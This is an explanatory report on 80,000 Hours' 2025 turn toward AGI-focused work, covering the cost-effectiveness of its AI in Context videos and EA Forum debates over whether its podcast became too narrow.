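She wrote that even the higher figure is towards the lower end of what 80,000 Hours considers worth paying in its other programmes. The range matters more for judging how much the video achieved. People spent about 157,000 hours reading the website in 2024. The video was worth about three years of that reading at 1/3, and about eleven days at 1/300.

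The team couldn't say which was closer. Messinger wrote that they lacked good data on who was watching and whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. They also weren't sure what they wanted viewers to do next. A reader who worked on evaluating animal charities asked what the project was aiming for, and Messinger agreed that it had no final measure of success, calling this the team's biggest open question. The third video came with clearer next steps and a new landing page, which should at least make it easier to see how many viewers do something afterwards.

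*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, 2025), an earlier estimate by outsiders, compared channels by the "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" each produced per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen multiplied the minutes people watched by three weights: how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches what the donor wants people to hear. By their estimate, good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while buying advertisements for existing videos would produce about eight minutes per dollar before adjustment. They put the cost of the AI 2027 video at $126,000, which was lower than Messinger's later figure because they used numbers from Floyd, who valued the staff time at less. By Messinger's December figures, the video produced about 525 minutes per dollar before any weighting,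 and the MechaHitler video about 144.

The comparison was a first attempt, and some of its data were poor. Michaël Trazzi, one of the creators it ranked, replied that it had his viewing time wrong by a factor of ten. With his corrections to the time and cost, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch accepted that there were probably mistakes but defended his cost figure because it included unpaid work. Better data would settle that part of the dispute, but not the choice of weights, which are judgements about whose attention matters. A donor who changes them can reorder the whole list.

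AI in Context and the podcast are hard to compare for the same reason. The channel released two long videos in 2025, each of which took nine to eleven weeks to make, and views of the first averaged about ten minutes. The podcast released 26 new interviews for people willing to spend hours on a single guest. A newcomer could reasonably start with the channel and move on to the podcast, but 80,000 Hours hasn't shown how many do.

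The two formats have also become a little more alike, now that the podcast's hosts make video essays too. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours for the third AI in Context video, and the first reader to respond to this asked when the channel would release the full interview.

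## Listeners' complaints that the show had narrowed, and the replies

Supporters and critics of the change argued about it in two long EA Forum discussions. The first, under 80,000 Hours' announcement in March 2025, was mostly about the organisation. By the time of the second, under Hutchinson's post in November, people had nearly eight months of episodes to judge, and they mostly discussed the podcast.

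### A separate name for the AGI work

Rockwell, the forum user whose comment got the highest score in March, was convinced that the new direction was valuable and was excited about it. But Rockwell wanted the AGI work to have its own name, and a lean version of the older 80,000 Hours to continue alongside it. The organisation had thirteen years of practice, a lot of trust and a high place in search results, which no smaller project could reproduce quickly. Breadth might also help with AI. If transformative AI is only five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast.

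Cody Fenwick replied for 80,000 Hours that the staff had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that this wouldn't settle what to do with their existing staff and site. He said the existing site didn't show how urgent they thought AI was, so they would have to change a lot of it with or without a new one. Fenwick accepted that they might lose part of their traditional audience, which could reduce their impact on AI. But he thought staying broad was risky too, because they would miss other audiences and fail to tell readers what they believed. He also saw less of a break with the past than Rockwell did, since 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for years and was keeping its career guide and older articles online.

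Jakob Lohmar argued that 80,000 Hours should keep giving career advice across causes, because at least one EA organisation should do so and, if there is only one, it should be 80,000 Hours. A commenter called Jason replied with a parallel argument that 80,000 Hours should become a strong organisation for AI careers, because there should be one right now and only 80,000 Hours can become one quickly. If both arguments are accepted, the question is which role another organisation could fill sooner.

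Probably Good already offered broad career advice in March 2025, but it was far less well known than 80,000 Hours. One AI safety supporter of 80,000 Hours' turn toward AGI thought Probably Good's website had improved a lot. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted cause-neutral resources to exist but didn't think his organisation was the right place for them at the time. Noah Birnbaum, who helps run the EA group at the University of Chicago, expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice and wasn't sure where to send them instead.

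The commenter zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, worried that the new focus would keep some people from ever joining the effective altruism movement. About 30% of people in the EA Survey said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. Romain Barbe recalled finding 80,000 Hours while looking for a way to do good at work, and would have skipped a website about AI. Years later, Barbe had managed the French translation of the 80,000 Hours career guide and was giving more to AI than to any other cause. Arden Koehler, who led the web programme, agreed that the new approach would miss some people, but hoped it would reach others, such as older people who respond more to urgency.

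This is one of the better arguments against the change, because it applies even for someone who cares only about AI. The EA Survey of late 2022 partly supports it. Among people who came to EA through 80,000 Hours, 28.6% gave global poverty the highest rating, nearly identical to the share among all respondents. The organisation was still bringing in people with other priorities, even though it ranked AI first. A site that also leads with AI might bring in fewer of them.

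### Notice, tone and a way back

Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, found it odd that 80,000 Hours' staff had made a decision likely to change the whole movement based only on their own beliefs, though he wasn't asking for a public vote. A younger reader, who had moved from medicine to biosecurity with the organisation's help, mainly wanted some warning. When someone asked what that would have achieved, the reader said other advice services could have prepared and student groups could have updated their courses.

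Messinger, then new to the staff, wrote that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the shift for more than a year, which she found reassuring. This is a decent answer to the charge of haste, but it also means the organisation had time to tell people, which would have taken very little effort.

Nick Laing, whose sympathies were with global health and animal welfare, objected most to the tone. He thought the announcement barely recognised that it would hurt people or shrink newcomers' route into EA. Bowerman apologised and wrote that he wished he had done more to soften the blow. He also said the organisation's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into EA. Laing replied that it brought many people into EA anyway and should have taken that loss into account.

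Others asked what would make 80,000 Hours change its mind. The user untanglerfish wanted it to commit in advance to returning to a broader focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a set amount or models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. People working on other causes would then know that the emergency had an end. Another commenter asked when the organisation would identify its warning signs, whether it would publish them, and how likely it thought the decision was to be wrong. No staff member replied to either commenter in the thread.

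The request looks more reasonable in hindsight, because 80,000 Hours later pushed back its own expected date for AGI and kept the strategy. It had good reasons, but it hadn't published a condition for changing course, so nobody outside the organisation could have predicted whether a later date would change the strategy.

David Mathers questioned the evidence for the date. The announcement had cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, and Mathers pointed out that a system could meet the forecast's criteria by passing a few benchmarks and assembling a complicated model car, yet still be unable to replace human workers. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy. He had used it mostly to show how far forecasts had moved.

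### Candour, and whether the organisation was impartial

Some readers liked the change because it was open. Neel Nanda thought that if the staff had strong views about where their advice led, it was far better to be honest than to give "the mere appearance of openness". The user calebp expected the change to help the organisation hire people who know a lot about AI, and noted that organisations struggle when their stated mission doesn't match what the staff care about. Agustín Covarrubias had worried that the bigger EA organisations would react too slowly to AI, and was very happy to see one of them move.

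Jason was less sure that honesty settled the matter. An adviser first decides how far to steer people, and only then how open to be about it. Therapists mostly keep their opinions out of sessions, and nobody thinks they are dishonest. So candour is a good reason to prefer the new 80,000 Hours to one that quietly steers people towards AI, but it is not a reason to prefer it to one that tries hard not to steer them.

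Matt Reardon made a related criticism in *the soul of ea is in trouble* (2025). He saw comparing causes as the core of EA, and thought 80,000 Hours was now in effect declaring that work finished. He thought the defence based on honesty assumed what it needed to prove. Being open about trying to get people into AI safety was an improvement if that had always been the aim. But if the aim was for people to do the most good, he argued, weighing causes still mattered, because some people would do more good by helping animals, and because the case for AI might contain a mistake that someone could find.

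Koehler replied that the organisation had always needed a proxy for doing good. It used to count career changes, and now it would count people helping AGI go well. She also denied that the analysis was finished. Bowerman had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, such as coups, misalignment and the rights of digital minds. This shows that the staff were still setting priorities, though among fewer options. Reardon, however, was worried about how those options compared with problems outside AI.

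The same disagreement had come up before the new strategy. The staff described 80,000 Hours as cause-neutral, meaning that it would follow the evidence to any cause, though it had a view about where the evidence pointed. One of its largest donors from 2014 to 2018 didn't believe it was cause-neutral in practice. The donor expected that an employee who came to doubt that AI should come first would leave, and that the organisation would stay as it was. The donor also kept meeting people who had left valuable work in other fields for AI jobs that suited them less.

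Koehler answered that the staff did revise their rankings, but that whether the organisation could actually demote AI was a good question she wanted to think about more. Larks, a supporter, called the 2025 shift a good application of cause neutrality, and it may have been. But it took 80,000 Hours further towards the cause it already ranked first, so it doesn't resolve the donor's doubt about whether the organisation could ever move away from AI.

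A few critics did not want more breadth. Geoffrey Miller supported the emphasis on AI but thought "helping the transition to AGI go well" assumed that a safe transition was possible. He wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for a halt. Koehler was more hopeful than Miller about AGI and less hopeful that it could be stopped, though she said work on how a pause might function fell within the new strategy.

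### Early worries about the podcast

The podcast team had already had a smaller version of this argument. In April 2021 Rob Wiblin and Keiran Harris introduced a separate feed of old episodes for people new to EA (*Launching a new resource*, 2021). They said the selection leaned towards longtermism, which gives great weight to how our actions affect the far future. Brian Tan asked them to add the Bollard interview on factory farming and one on global health. Wiblin and Harris made a second feed, on ten global problems, that included both. The third interview in the original feed, 80,000 Hours' *Effective Altruism* (2021), is now with Alexander Berger on global health.

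The problem took little work to fix because the interviews already existed. But in 2025, each new episode on another subject took time that the team wanted to spend on AI.

In a comment on the March announcement, Forumite argued that this trade was worse than it looked. A single interview could bring people and money to a neglected issue, as Forumite thought Meghan Barrett's had done for insects. Most of those people, Forumite argued, would not otherwise have put the same effort into AI. Forumite suggested that other groups could record episodes for the feed, or for an offshoot of it, and 80,000 Hours could reject any that weren't good enough.

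Rodriguez replied the same day with the team's 80% plan. She had loved covering invertebrate welfare, global health and wild animals, and was very sad to do less of it, but she endorsed the decision. She didn't take up the idea of outside producers. Using them would have saved the hosts a lot of interviewing, but someone would still have had to check the episodes, and the feed would have conflicted with the strategy. 80,000 Hours sometimes cross-posts other podcasts there, though the episode it chose in November 2026 was also about AI.

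### "I have recommended it to zero people"

By November the complaints were more concrete. Matt Lerner wrote that he listened much less, partly because he already thought about AI at work and partly because he didn't enjoy hearing about it, even though it was important. He had also stopped sharing many episodes with people outside EA. He said most of them were sick of AI but would happily have listened to three hours on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later.

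FJehn had recommended the show to dozens of people, but to nobody since the change. The user sn worked in AI and was interested in safety, but had liked the podcast more before, and now had fewer friends outside EA who were willing to listen to it. HillaryfromCanada compared the newer episodes to a firehose and missed the interviews with Rachel Glennerster and Karen Levy. Christoph Hartmann said he now recommended 80,000 Hours as a whole less often, and always with a caveat.

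Lerner didn't think other podcasts filled the gap. Dwarkesh Patel's was mostly about AI, Hear This Idea appeared irregularly, and Lerner had little hope of finding interviews like those with Christopher Brown on slavery or Hannah Ritchie anywhere else. This should matter to 80,000 Hours, because its method favours work that few other people are doing. Vasco Grilo suggested Hard Drugs, a show about medical innovation, for anyone who wanted episodes about vaccines.

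These comments are good evidence that the show lost some keen listeners, but they give little idea of how many. The podcast had about 127,000 subscribers, and four people said they enjoyed, used or recommended it less. Those four chose to comment, and did so on a forum whose users are mostly committed to EA and so more likely than most listeners to want episodes about global health or animals. Lerner's comment scored 108 points against 79 for Hutchinson's post, so plenty of readers thought it worth seeing. But some votes on the forum count for more than others, and an upvote doesn't mean that the voter stopped listening too.

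I worry more about losing recommendations than about losing listeners. If FJehn stops telling friends about the show, some people will never hear of it, and their absence won't appear as a decline in any figure. Growth on YouTube could easily hide the loss.

### Repetition and familiar guests

Ozzie Gooen found a lot of non-technical discussion of AI highly repetitive, with little progress on the recurring questions. He urged the team to look for new subtopics instead of following each week's controversy. Hutchinson agreed that it was crucial to find things that were actually different, and asked him for suggestions.

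In March the user JWS asked for guests with well-reasoned doubts about the organisation's view of AGI, and named several, including Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet. JWS thought the show had mostly aired criticisms of details. If the guests all agreed, outsiders might see the new strategy as an untested conclusion, and the episodes would do little to persuade anyone who didn't already trust the AI safety community. 80,000 Hours could point to some exceptions, including its 2024 episode on why people disagree so much about AI risk.

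Yarrow Bouchard returned to this in November, suggesting Chollet again along with Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, and praising Toby Ord's interview for its scepticism about the usual graphs. Bouchard argued that even hosts who were 95% sure that current methods would lead to AGI would gain from such guests, because people who only talk to those who agree with them forget what needs explaining. This seems right to me, and the team could invite such guests without reducing its focus on AI.

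HillaryfromCanada wanted guests from more varied backgrounds, arguing that the people discussing AI risk were mostly white men from rich countries with narrow technical interests, much like the people building the technology. Guests from other regions, faiths, generations and kinds of work might notice different dangers and suggest different solutions. Bouchard's list would do little about this, since sceptical AI researchers would still come from the same field. Hutchinson replied that AI risk was a huge subject and that understanding it would take much more work, but she didn't address the guests' backgrounds.

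She said that interviews like Hugh White's, another of HillaryfromCanada's favourites, were still central to the show, but that those like Glennerster's and Levy's would become rarer. White's interview came out after the March announcement, so at least one of the episodes this listener valued came from the new strategy.

### Who the show is for

Lerner supported the aim of informing people with power, but his main point was that the most valuable new listeners would be decision-makers who weren't AI specialists or hadn't yet formed firm views. He thought a niche show for people who already cared about AI would never reach them.

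Wiblin, who gave the fullest answer, said the show now had a different theory of how listening leads to good results, and he didn't expect it to be as interesting to forum readers again. He thought it might even be right for the show to become less interesting in general. His example was the AI Policy Podcast, which he found much less interesting than his own show used to be but very influential. A dull show will fail to persuade people who aren't convinced, but it may do well at giving useful material to people whom something else has convinced, or at improving understanding among those already working on AI.

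He also thought Lerner was picturing the wrong kind of listener. An interview that goes over familiar arguments adds little for regular subscribers on audio apps, but YouTube can recommend it to people who have never heard those arguments, and a good explanation may persuade them. Lerner found this very helpful.

Hutchinson had used a similar argument with sn, who feared that too many episodes would feel like spam and make people unsubscribe. She replied that most recent growth had come from YouTube, where people rarely find episodes through a subscription, and sn agreed that more episodes were not a bad thing in that case. Hutchinson called her view tentative, because the YouTube audience might prove less valuable. Another listener found the interviews too long for newcomers and asked for versions of 30 to 60 minutes. Hutchinson said the team was interested in trying different lengths and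 had begun adding short written summaries to transcripts.

The success of AI in Context gives Wiblin's side some support, but we can't tell from its dramatic films whether Lerner's friends would sit through a three-hour interview, or whether a stranger who watched one would watch another.

### What Wiblin conceded

After defending the strategy, Wiblin largely accepted the criticism of the show. He had started to worry on his own that it had been too narrow and repetitive that year. He told Lerner that "we've swung too far away from what people like about the show", and agreed with him about why general interest mattered. For the next year, he planned to look for less expected guests and viewpoints, and a wider range of topics.

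This was nine days after Hutchinson had confirmed the 80% figure, and Wiblin didn't say it would change. The show did not become noticeably broader in the parts of 2026 for which there is a complete list of releases, nearly all of which were about AI.

The show's approach to AI became more varied. The 2026 interviews with MacAskill and Gewirtz were less predictable than another debate about when AGI will arrive, and they partly provide what Gooen wanted. They help Lerner much less, whose friends didn't want to hear about AI at all.
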